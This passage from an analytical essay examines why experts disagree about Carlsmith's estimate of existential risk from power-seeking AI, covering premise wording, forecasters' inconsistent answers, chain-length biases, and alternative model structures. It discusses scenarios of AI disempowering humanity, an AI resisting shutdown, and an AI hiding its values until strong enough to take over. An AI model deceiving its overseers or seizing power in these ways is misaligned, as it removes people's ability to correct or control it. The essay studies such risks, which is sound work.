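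Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40%, but assigned the vast majority of it to systems that were only subtly misaligned. Carlsmith had worse outcomes in mind, and did not think misalignment divided neatly into subtle cases and decades-long deception. They gave the same number here, but this difference also affected the premises about disempowerment and catastrophe.

The word "much" is also ambiguous. On Soares's reading, a delay of months could count as "much harder" if somebody deployed a capable system that quickly. Another reader might take the phrase to mean a problem that good researchers fail to solve for decades. Soares's 95% is easier to defend on his own reading than on this one, where it would be extreme.

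Two critics of Carlsmith's estimate argued publicly about what one of its premises meant. One mocked the estimate for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. The other, who also thought the estimate was wrong in important ways, replied that the premise was about whether there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category than agentic AI, not whether anyone would try. The first critic accepted the correction.

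The commenter then put the premise at about 90%, and a third person offered to bet against such a low number. The third person proposed testing whether spending towards APS systems exceeded $1 billion a year, which they thought it already did. The commenter had meant a much larger sum, and agreed that people would very probably pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system immediately. They were still unsure whether some other kind of AI might be more competitive by the time anyone could build an APS system. After more thought, they moved to perhaps 95%. The two hardly disagreed about current demand, which was what the third person was judging, while the commenter was judging whether APS systems would still be the best option later.

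### The split over the last premise

The 21 superforecasters who worked alone mostly split into two groups on whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Nine gave at least 95%. Eight gave 20% or less, counting one who gave two low answers. The other four gave between 50% and 78%.

The experts may have disagreed because they had different values. Two people can expect the same future and disagree about how bad it is. Aschenbrenner was willing to halve the probability of catastrophe because he thought training might give an AI good values, as evolution had done for humans. Carlsmith asked whether a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would end up with anything like human morality. If it wouldn't, and Aschenbrenner was still neutral between its values and his own, Carlsmith suspected that they disagreed more deeply about ethics.

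Values probably can't explain the lowest answers, though. Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Tarsney all argued that losing power might not be so bad, but they still gave 50%, 75% and 80%. To reach 5% on values alone, someone would have to think that 19 out of 20 permanent, unintended losses of human power leave the future roughly as good as it could have been. That view is possible, especially for someone who expects only mild systems ever to take over, but it is unusual.

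The forecasters may also have read "disempowerment" differently. Garfinkel singled it out as the idea in the report that most needed clarifying. Aschenbrenner said his objection to the final premise was probably mostly to how Carlsmith had framed the term. His 20% for disempowerment covered mostly the catastrophic kind. If it had covered only that kind, the final premise would follow almost automatically and should have been near 100%. He gave it 50%, which halves the product of his first five answers from about 1% to the 0.5% he stated. Part of that reduction may therefore remove mild cases that he had already left out.

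A third possibility is that people did not assume the earlier premises were true. The anonymous computer scientist gave the last premise a probability far below 0.1%, and a note beside it in Carlsmith's table raises the possibility that this reviewer misinterpreted the premise. Such a number makes sense as the chance that AI will ever cause an existential catastrophe, but it is very hard to defend as the chance that humanity permanently losing power would be one.

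Several superforecasters' answers fit the same pattern. The probability that all six premises are true can't be higher than the answer to any one of them. But one forecaster gave the last premise 10% and the total 15%. Another gave 6% and 5%, which would require an 83% probability that the first five premises are all true, although the same person gave high-impact failures only 7%. A third gave the last premise 20% and the total as "20% or around 0%". The six answers imply a total of around 0%, while the 20% repeats the answer to the last premise. These forecasters may have included other kinds of AI catastrophe in their totals, but at least some of them seem to have treated the last premise as a question about catastrophe in general.

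Across the whole group, the eight people with low answers on the last premise had a median of just under 3% for disempowerment, compared with 20% for the nine with high answers. We would expect this if doubt about the scenario was lowering people's final answers. But some doubters still gave high final answers. One forecaster gave 4% for disempowerment and 100% for catastrophe, and Thorstad gave 0.5% and 98%. One person in the low group gave 33% for disempowerment and 20% for catastrophe, and disbelief in AI takeovers can't easily explain that low final answer.

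Failure to condition seems to be the best explanation for some of the lowest answers, while different values and different ideas of disempowerment better explain the moderate ones. Failure to condition probably doesn't fully explain even the low answers. After the forecasters had been able to challenge each other, the larger group's median was 40%, no higher than before, although newcomers may account for that.

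In a few cases, even the number an expert had given was unclear. Good Judgment's original data recorded one superforecaster's answer to various questions as 0.01%. Carlsmith read the same person's review and replaced those figures with entries such as "No answer" and "<.5% or 5%". The reviewers' table gives the computer scientist's timelines answer as more than 99%, with a note that it might be ".99%", which is just under 1% if taken literally.

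### Separating words from beliefs

The simplest check is to have experts restate the question. Carlsmith's form asked reviewers to summarise his argument, and Garfinkel did so at length, partly in his own terms so that any misreading would show. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically right, but that describing planning as simulation was more specific than he had in mind, a difference they later discussed in the comments. Aschenbrenner wrote only that the overall argument was clear. His narrower reading of disempowerment appeared much later, beside his probability for that premise. Asking experts to restate each node just before they give a number for it would work better.

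Sample cases test the boundaries of a term. Garfinkel proposed several for disempowerment, and Carlsmith said how he would classify them:

| Case | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone, or imprison or persecute humans under a government that ignores them | Yes, and close to what Carlsmith mainly imagines |
| Digital copies of human brains gain nearly all the power through voluntary trade, though most humans would not have wanted this on reflection | An edge case, if the copies don't count as human |
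| A benign AI dictator resists being shut down, but people can still direct plenty of resources as they wish | No |

Carlsmith added a case of his own, in which nobody persecutes humans but they lose the resources to pursue their aims, particularly on the scale of space settlement. He counted that as disempowerment. A forecaster who pictures people living comfortably on Earth might not count it as disempowerment, or might do so but not consider it a catastrophe. If experts classified ten such cases before giving any probabilities, the modeller would know which experts shared a definition.

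Asking each expert for a number under each definition then shows how much the wording matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert gives a node 70% using a broad definition and another gives it 20% using a narrow one. Asked about both definitions, the first says 70% for the broad one and 30% for the narrow one, while the second says 60% and 20%. They are only 10 points apart under either definition, so the other 40 points of their original disagreement came from using different definitions. The superforecaster who answered everything twice had already done half of this exercise. Someone needed to ask the others for two answers as well, and to keep each pair separate.

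For the last premise, a facilitator could describe a particular takeover as if it had already happened and ask whether it is an existential catastrophe. An expert whose answer moves from 5% to 95% had probably not been assuming the earlier premises. If two experts agree about every case but give different answers to the general premise, they disagree about which kind of takeover is likely. If they disagree about the cases, they have different values or mean different things by "existential catastrophe", and reading out the definition should show which.

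### What a dollar threshold settles

A measurable threshold can make a vague word testable. For "high-impact" failures, Carlsmith gave the example of failures that collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. This threshold excludes minor accidents, doesn't change with inflation, and gives people with very different ideas of "high-impact" the same minimum.

The $1 trillion threshold left Garfinkel unsure what kind of damage to imagine. His examples included a financial crash, a pandemic that starts with a laboratory leak, a policy that slows economic growth and the collapse of a valuable company. These could all cost the same amount while requiring very different degrees of misalignment. The threshold also applies to losses "collectively", and Carlsmith did not set a period over which they must occur. Losses of $25 billion a year for 40 years would reach it without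 any single event that frightened people.

The threshold can also exclude the danger itself. Carlsmith agreed that AI systems could outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage", for example by running a successful economy of their own and expanding into space much faster than humans. An expert who thought this was the most likely route to disempowerment would have to give high-impact failures a low probability.

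What an expert pictures at this step also affects their estimate for the next one. A trillion-dollar market crash is fairly easy to imagine but a long way from a takeover, so someone who pictures it should give high-impact failures a high probability and disempowerment a low one. Someone who pictures an armed seizure of power should do the opposite. Aschenbrenner gave 65% and 20%, while the anonymous software engineer gave 10% and 90%. Multiplied together, these come to 13% and 9%, and Garfinkel's 50% and 30% come to 15%. The three look far apart on each premise, but they nearly agree on the chance that misaligned systems do enormous damage and then take over. The engineer gave 10% because he or she expected warning shots to prompt corrections, however, so the difference may not be purely verbal. Garfinkel suggested skipping the trillion-dollar step and estimating the chance of disempowerment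 directly. That would remove this confusion, but the model would no longer show whether an expert expects people to prevent the first disaster or to recover from it.

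## Does splitting the argument into steps distort the total?

Skipping the trillion-dollar step, as Garfinkel suggested, would also shorten the chain. Some of Carlsmith's critics think the chain's length is itself a problem. They accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy, which is splitting an event into many steps, giving each one a moderate probability, and multiplying these into a total that is far too low. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who split the case for AI catastrophe into five stages, credits Yudkowsky with the name.

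### How a long chain could lower the total

People tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100% because such numbers sound overconfident. This caution compounds across a chain of steps. Six steps at 80% multiply to 26%, while six at 95% multiply to 74%. Few people could explain why a claim about AI in 2070 deserves 80% and not 95%, but using 95% at every step nearly triples the total.

Soares made the same point with even odds in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% at every step will get roughly 1 in 64 (1.6%) with six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. The 5% falling in that range is weak evidence on its own, since Carlsmith's answers for the individual steps ranged from 40% to 95%.

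The critics also say that when people judge the later steps, they don't fully account for the earlier ones having already happened. Their standard example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. He listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who clears the first few hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should give him better chances at the later ones.

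Judging each step separately can make the total much too low. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the first, each of six steps has a 95% chance of happening, and in the second, each has a 50% chance. Someone who judges every step separately will give each the average, 72.5%, and the product is about 15%. But the true total is the average of 74% and 1.6%, or about 38%. To reach it, each step must be judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The second step should then get 79%, because the first step's success is evidence of the first kind of world, and the sixth should get 93%.

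Soares expected real answers to rise in this way. He added that the future usually surprises forecasters, so if the first two stages someone predicted come true, that person was probably right about the rest too. But conditioning can also lower an answer, for example if a trillion dollars of damage makes the world more cautious.

The third complaint is that multiplying the steps' probabilities leaves out routes to catastrophe in which one of the steps doesn't happen. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland raised the related worry that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk would bias everyone's estimates downwards.

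### Why Carlsmith kept the steps

Carlsmith had listed these dangers in his own report, but he thought the critics' remedy could be just as misleading. Some claims require many things to be true, such as his example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Splitting this prediction into steps shows how unlikely it is, while a single question about the whole story could hide that. He also thought that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a multi-step argument. Bostrom attached no probabilities to the steps, so readers can't tell how likely he considered the outcome.

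In the comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Gregory Lewis wrote that better forecasters often break questions down like this, although the longest chain he had used himself had four steps. He thought this helps because people overestimate the chance that something will happen. They hear about a clash between two countries and think of war, and going through the stages in between usually lowers their estimate. He also warned of the opposite mistake, in which someone lists several routes to an outcome, finds none of them too improbable, and wrongly concludes that the outcome must be very likely.

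Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took a position between the two sides. He argued that most scenarios as specific as an AI takeover never happen, so a high probability needs a good argument, and the argument for takeover depends on several separate things going wrong. But he agreed that multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give too low a total when people are competently trying to bring something about. In that case, the main uncertainty is how hard the task is and how hard they are trying. These affect every step, and a forecaster should estimate them directly. Christiano thought people had strong incentives to build powerful AI, so his point applies well to the first two premises, but less well to disempowerment, which people have strong reasons to avoid.

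Carlsmith proposed dealing with common causes by making them premises of the argument. In his election forecast, Silver could have first asked whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, the premises Carlsmith suggested were a sudden takeoff, general institutional incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He saw less reason to link the difficulty of alignment to how soon APS systems arrive.

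Carlsmith doubted that the routes his argument omits could change the total much. Almost any story in which misaligned AI ends humanity's prospects includes huge damage, humanity losing power and a catastrophe, so the omitted routes are mostly ones where the premise about incentives or the premise about alignment is false. For example, someone could build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, deploy one by accident, or get alignment wrong even though it was easy. Carlsmith didn't think such cases made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%.

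That still leaves him a long way from Soares, who got 77% from the three-premise version of the argument. Soares then tried the six-premise version, choosing his numbers quickly, and got 69%:

0.85 × 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.00 ≈ 0.69

He had guessed that six steps would give him a lower figure, and they did. But someone who believes the premises can multiply six probabilities and still get a high total, so most of the gap between 5% and 77% must come from the two men's different views about AI.

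### Fewer steps and reversed wording

Carlsmith's appendix contains three other versions of the argument. The shortest, which Soares answered, has three premises. Carlsmith gave 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to the merged final premise, which multiply to 4.6%.

He lowered the alignment answer from 40% to 35% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives. He thought that without them, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Together, the two answers imply that he gave the alignment premise a probability of only 15% if incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

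Carlsmith's three-premise total was slightly lower than his original 5.1%, a difference too small to matter with such rough inputs. If the length of the chain had been holding his estimate down, the new total should have been noticeably higher. It should have been slightly higher in any case, because the shorter version also covers catastrophes without strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage. But this is a weak test, because Carlsmith had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions. He admitted that the exercise probably did little to remove the bias.

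The other two versions reverse the wording. The reader estimates the chance that APS systems don't become feasible (35%), then the chance that alignment isn't much harder (65%), and then the chance that no catastrophe follows (80%). Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the three is true, so the chance of avoiding it is 1 − 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 95%. Carlsmith reversed the wording because some people think it is more responsible to be sceptical, and so give low probabilities to whatever claim they see. With the wording reversed, that habit would raise the estimate of the risk.

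Soares replied that reversing the wording doesn't help with the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who answers 50% to all three reversed questions gets a 7 in 8 chance of safety, and with six questions the chance is 63 in 64. These totals are equivalent to the 1 in 8 and 1 in 64 chances of catastrophe under the original wording. He would have preferred a different structure that lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

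### Comparing the products with the stated totals

The published answers allow a rough check. If the critics are right, people's overall estimates should often be higher than the product of their answers for the individual steps.

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for all six premises, and for eight of those nine the product is close to the total they stated. The exception is Kokotajlo, who stated 65% but whose answers imply about 44%. He explained that his real view was more pessimistic than his six answers implied, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. A small change in each answer would close the gap, since the geometric mean of his six answers is 87% and a geometric mean of 93% would give 65%.

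In an extra question, Good Judgment explained to the 21 superforecasters the worry that using several premises biases the result downwards. It asked whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different figure from the one they would have given without the steps, and if so, in which direction. The explanation may have encouraged some of them to notice a gap, but in most cases their published totals show none.

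Four of the 21 sets of answers cannot be compared, because they lack an answer or a single-figure total, or are averages of two sets. Of the other 17 people, 13 gave a total close to the product of their answers for the steps. The median product for all 17 is 0.23%, and the median stated total is 0.3%. The table shows the four who differed, along with Kokotajlo. The products are new calculations from the published answers.

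| | Implied total | Stated total | Stated ÷ implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Superforecaster AI Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| Superforecaster AI Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| Superforecaster Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Superforecaster Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

Mild caution can't explain the two largest gaps, which are those of Experts 4 and 9. Expert 4's six answers have a geometric mean of 20%, but they would need a mean of 61% to reach the stated 5%. Both forecasters may have misread the last premise. If we change only that answer to Carlsmith's 95%, Expert 9's product rises from 0.4% to 3.9%, which removes most of the gap in ratio terms. Expert 4's rises only to 0.11%, still about 44 times lower than the stated total. Expert 4 must have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, failed to condition at more than one step, or given a total without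 checking it against the other answers.

If the stated total describes the same event as the product of the six answers, any mismatch is an inconsistency. If the total also includes other kinds of AI catastrophe, it can consistently be higher than the product, but not lower. Non-expert 6's total is lower, so those answers are inconsistent either way. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the six answers or the total should change. Aschenbrenner and the other reviewers gave only rough probabilities, so small mismatches mean very little.

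The matches are also less reassuring than they look, because at least some forecasters must have multiplied their answers and written down the result. Nobody would reach a total of 0.000002% by intuition. Garfinkel got his 0.4% by multiplying his six answers. He was surprised by how small it was and would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the number of steps might have pulled his estimate down, even if the argument really does have many steps. Lifland's answers multiply to exactly the 30% he stated, although he complained about the method. To find out whether the steps changed anyone's estimate, the organisers needed to get a total from each person before showing them the premises.

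### What experiments on probability judgement suggest

Psychologists have studied how people judge events with several parts, using problems much simpler than the future of AI. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between two kinds of bet. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 48% (0.9 to the power of seven) and the first bet's was 50%. They seem to have started from the 90% and not reduced it enough.

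This supports Carlsmith and Lewis. If someone finds each step towards an AI catastrophe fairly likely, their direct estimate of the whole chain may be too high, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct it. Garfinkel's surprise at the product of his own estimates would then be a sign that the method was working.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) points to an effect in the opposite direction. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and an event seems more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen. This is called the unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the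 average was 32% as a single category, and the averages for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

Carlsmith's six premises list separately the ways humanity could avoid a catastrophe: APS systems might not be feasible, people might have little reason to build them, alignment might be easy, and so on. Someone who considers these possibilities one by one may give them more weight together than they would give to "humanity will be fine", which lowers the estimated risk. A questionnaire that listed six routes to catastrophe should have the opposite effect.

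People also seem to neglect whatever a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each branch would be responsible. People who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree with several major branches missing and should have given that category about 47% to account for them, but gave it only 14%. Readers of Carlsmith's report could similarly neglect scenarios that don't fit the six premises, and adding a percentage point or two for them might be too little.

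The marble bets suggest that a direct estimate will be too high, while the other two experiments suggest that one divided into steps can be too low. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to Carlsmith's argument, because none of the three experiments used a chain of conditional judgements about an unprecedented event. But the results make it risky to assume that either the product or the direct estimate is unbiased.

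## How much of the disagreement is about the structure of the model?

An expert can assess six premises soundly and still think the model should use different ones. Several of Carlsmith's reviewers held roughly this view, and the published table reflects their objections.

Soares answered Carlsmith's shorter version, which merges the last three premises into one, and gave that merged premise 95%. For comparison, multiplying other people's answers to the same three premises gives 84% for Kokotajlo and 25% for Carlsmith. But we can't recover three separate answers from Soares's single number. Wallace left the catastrophe premise blank, and the anonymous computer scientist left out alignment difficulty. A blank could mean that the reviewer rejected the premise, didn't understand it or had nothing to add. Wallace's blank makes little difference, because his other five answers multiply to 1.7%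 and he stated a total of 2%.

The MTAIR team ran into this problem when it loaded the reviewers' answers into its 2023 version of Carlsmith's argument. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the software shows "null" instead of a total for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the risk. Any average of the other totals leaves these reviewers out. Soares and the computer scientist stated totals near opposite ends of the table, so dropping people who don't fit the structure can make opinion look less divided than it is.

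Other reviewers filled in every cell but asked for a different model. The AI researcher Neel Nanda wanted a separate node for warning shots. Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people hand power to AI systems voluntarily, which need not involve a trillion dollars of damage. The anonymous software engineer wanted a simpler argument with less detail. Lifland put the six-premise risk at 30% but the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%, so he thought the model left out 5 to 10 percentage points of risk.

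### Warning shots and misuse

Nanda's extra node would separate two questions that Carlsmith's disempowerment premise combines: whether an early failure leaves people time to react, and whether they use that time well. Suppose two experts both give disempowerment a 50% probability. The first thinks there is a 50% chance of an early failure that leaves time to react, and is sure that people would act on it. The second is sure that such a failure would happen, but thinks there is a 50% chance that people would ignore it. Better emergency planning could lower the second expert's estimate but not the first's.

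In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thought few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. He was also pessimistic about how the world would respond to a warning. He called covid a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a bioweapon before anyone stopped it, he could readily picture research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres.

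Soares conceded that this disaster might be enough, but expected it not to happen because it requires such a narrow range of ability. On that scenario, then, they disagreed mostly about how often people would get a warning and much less about how people would respond to one, which Carlsmith's six numbers can't show. He was also considering changing his disempowerment estimate to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar failures and complete takeovers.

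The computer scientist objected that Carlsmith's framing neglects the correlation between catastrophes from misaligned AI and catastrophes from people misusing AI. If criminals caused a disaster with AI, for example, it could serve as a warning shot, and governments might impose controls that also stop misaligned systems. But poor security could make both kinds of catastrophe more likely. Someone who models the two risks separately therefore can't simply add the results. If each has a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is anywhere between 10%, if they always occur together, and 20%, if they never do.

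### What happens by default

A deeper objection is about what happens when nobody has a good plan. In Carlsmith's model, this kind of catastrophe happens only if every premise is true. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls such a model conjunctive. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause catastrophe.

Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, such a position might be that the leading developers have agreed to slow down and use weaker, aligned systems to police dangerous ones. He thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to consider whether a particular system would take over, when safety requires that no developer ever release a system that does. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing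 such a system, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower it. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future was too broad a task, because the estimate would also have to account for human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

Soares gave an example of an argument that lists what must go right. He supposed that to survive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. He assigned these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and stressed that they were not his own estimates. Multiplying these gives a 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5% chance of survival, so the risk is 77.5%.

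If the three conditions are independent and any one of them is enough to save us, catastrophe requires all three to fail. With the same three numbers, the risk is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 5%. By coincidence, this result and the previous one are almost exactly the totals that Soares and Carlsmith gave. Two people could therefore disagree about the total risk as much as Soares and Carlsmith did while agreeing on all three numbers.

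The two models also respond differently to the same evidence:

| News about alignment | Risk if all three are needed | Risk if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None (75% chance that it is fairly easy) | 77.5% | 5% |
| Good news raises the chance to 90% | 73% | 2% |
| Researchers show that it is easy (100%) | 70% | 0% |
| Bad news lowers the chance to 50% | 85% | 10% |

A breakthrough that removes the whole risk in one model barely changes it in the other. The models also imply different priorities. If all three measures are needed, adding ten percentage points to one of their probabilities helps most when it goes to preparation time, which has the lowest probability. If one is enough, it helps most when it goes to alignment, which has the highest. The two models rank the three measures in opposite orders, although Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with different totals may still give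 the same answer about which measures help most.

Neither extreme is believable. Carlsmith replied to Soares that humanity would have some chance of surviving even with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a not very competent research community might still solve an easy problem. We can include this by adding a parameter, s, for the chance of survival when some of the conditions hold but not all. With Soares's illustrative numbers, all three conditions hold with a probability of 22.5%, none holds with a probability of 5%, and the other 72.5% is in between. If humanity survives for certain with all three and never with none, then:

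risk = 0.05 + 0.725 × (1 − s)

The result is 77.5% when s is 0, about 41% when s is 0.5, and 5% when s is 1. The two structures now correspond to two values of s, a number that experts could estimate.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and others think that societies often manage without a full plan, which in this model means a fairly high s. Carlsmith gave some reasons for this view. He expected long delays between building a system and relying on it widely, and doubted that an army would put all its nuclear weapons under the control of the first advanced AI it obtained. He also noted that developers could deploy systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and withdraw them. He thought it misleading to picture one big red button that people press with almost no data about what will follow.

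Soares expected the period before a catastrophe to be chaotic. In one of his examples, a government is already recklessly using a copy of an unsafe system, so the developers decide that releasing their own version is the lesser danger. He likened saying "maybe it won't be very hard to align these things" to saying "maybe my code won't have bugs".

With most technologies, people have had time to learn from accidents, which supports Karnofsky's side. But if Soares is right that few serious AI failures would be survivable, that record is much less relevant. Experts who disagree about warning shots should therefore also disagree about s.

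### Alignment and catastrophe in a race

Carlsmith's premises concern what happens by 2070, but his model doesn't represent the dates of events before then. Froolow, who builds models in health economics, argued in an entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest that the order of events matters. If researchers solve alignment in 2050, they prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened in 2055.

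Froolow kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration. The model then runs three tracks against each other:

- an out-of-control AI passes through Carlsmith's steps and causes a catastrophe
- researchers find a complete solution to alignment
- something else ends humanity's prospects first, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic, permanent totalitarian rule or the deliberate misuse of AI

The computer runs the model thousands of times. In each run, it draws dates at random from survey answers, determines whether each step succeeds, and records which track finishes first. Froolow fixed each step's probability at the survey average and let only the dates vary, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure.

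Froolow's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk gave a median date of 2054–2057 for catastrophe, depending on how the question was asked, and 2060 for alignment. A model that used only the medians would always place alignment a few years too late. But about 20% of responses put alignment before catastrophe.

A small example with invented dates shows why the spread matters. Suppose catastrophe is equally likely to be due in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070. The medians are 2055 and 2060. If the dates are independent, there are nine equally likely pairs, and alignment comes first in three of them:

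| | Alignment in 2050 | Alignment in 2060 | Alignment in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe due in 2045 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Catastrophe due in 2055 | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Catastrophe due in 2065 | In time | In time | Too late |

Alignment therefore prevents a third of the catastrophes. This assumes that the two dates vary independently. If the same progress brings both forward, so that 2045 is always paired with 2050, 2055 with 2060 and 2065 with 2070, alignment always comes five years too late and prevents none of them.

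In Froolow's full model, the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. Some of that reduction came from runs in which another disaster happened first. Moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 had a larger effect, roughly halving the risk, because researchers then had longer to work on alignment.

Froolow acknowledged weaknesses in the model. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and they did not ask respondents to assume that the catastrophe would happen by 2070. The model treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, whereas real progress may come in stages and be only partial. It assumes that time is the limit on alignment research, though money or expertise might matter more, and it leaves out the possibility that governments speed up or slow down the work as the danger grows. The risk fell substantially further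 in an exploratory version where a reliable test for misalignment could also stop the AI track, so the result depends heavily on what counts as success.

The model may also double-count the chance that researchers solve alignment in time. Someone who says that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe has probably already allowed for that chance, so subtracting the runs in which researchers succeed would allow for it again. Froolow tried to avoid this by using Carlsmith's alignment premise only for the case where alignment is so easy that nobody has to work on it, but the respondents may not have divided the question that way.

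The 6.7% is therefore not clearly a better estimate than the 9.8%, and Froolow did not claim that the new model was better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. But the comparison shows that a modeller can change the total by about a third without changing anyone's probability for any step. Most current risk models are still static, and Jackson and colleagues say that modellers could represent change over time only by adding many more uncertain parameters.

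### Bostrom and Goertzel in one tree

Froolow searched three online forums and found only one published structural model of AI risk, Carlsmith's. Barrett and Baum had published an older one, a fault tree, in an academic journal. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses that fault tree to compare the conflicting views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's book.

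The total is the product of the probabilities of the tree's six conditions. For convenience, Baum and colleagues gave three conditions a probability of 1: that superintelligence is possible, that someone builds the "seed" AI, and that nothing deters the resulting system. They matched three of Goertzel's objections to the remaining conditions. The last column is a new calculation, using the same logarithmic method as for Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner.

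| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6: an AI can hide its values until it is strong enough to take over | 0.5: it will give itself away before it learns to deceive people | 11% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9: this is very difficult | 0.4: human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard | 50% |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 0.95: it will protect the goals it has | 0.5: very intelligent minds may converge on the same values | 39% |
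| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

Baum and colleagues chose these numbers themselves after reading what Bostrom and Goertzel had written. Neither man supplied them, though Goertzel commented on a draft. Baum and colleagues said they had put little effort into the estimates, had low confidence in them and offered them mainly as an illustration. The shares of the gap therefore reflect how the modellers interpreted the two men's views. For example, containment accounts for only 11% because they decided that spotting an AI's bad values was a small part of containing it and set the difference at 0.1. When they weighted each position by how plausible they found it, the total probability was about 25%, which they thought was probably too high because they had treated the creation of a seed AI as certain.

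Using one tree for both men also turned their whole disagreement into differences between numbers, but part of Goertzel's view doesn't fit in the tree. Baum and colleagues point out that if AI systems converge on common values, a system that starts with good values could drift towards bad ones. Their tree has no such route, because every catastrophe in it requires that people failed to give the AI safe goals. Convergence can therefore only lower Goertzel's total in the tree, although it could also raise the actual risk.

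The tree also lacks a link between containment and values. Bostrom favoured strict isolation for an AI project, while Goertzel and a co-author argued that an AI would be less likely to go wrong if it had plenty of contact with people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolation cuts the chance of containment failing from 0.6 to 0.4, but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.8 because the AI has fewer opportunities to learn from people. Multiplying the two chances shows that isolation raises the risk slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. A modeller who changed only the containment number would conclude that isolation had cut the risk by a third.

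### Dividing a gap between structure and numbers

To find out how much of a disagreement is structural, a modeller can ask each expert to fill in both experts' structures. Take Soares's three conditions again. Expert A thinks any one of them is enough, and gives them 50%, 75% and 60%. Expert B thinks humanity needs all three, and gives them 40%, 50% and 50%. Their totals are 5% and 90%. Putting each person's numbers into the other's structure completes the grid:

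| | One is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A's numbers | 5% | 77.5% |
| B's numbers | 15% | 90% |

Getting from A's 5% to B's 90% means changing both the structure of the model and its numbers. If the structure changes first, it adds 72.5 percentage points and the numbers then add 12.5. If the numbers change first, they add 10 points and the structure then adds 75. Because the split depends on the order, the fair approach is to average the two, which attributes about 74 of the 85 points, or 87% of the gap, to structure.

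Carlsmith and Soares are the only pair in the published reviews for whom we can fill in such a grid, because both of them answered the six-premise version and the three-premise version:

| | Six premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|
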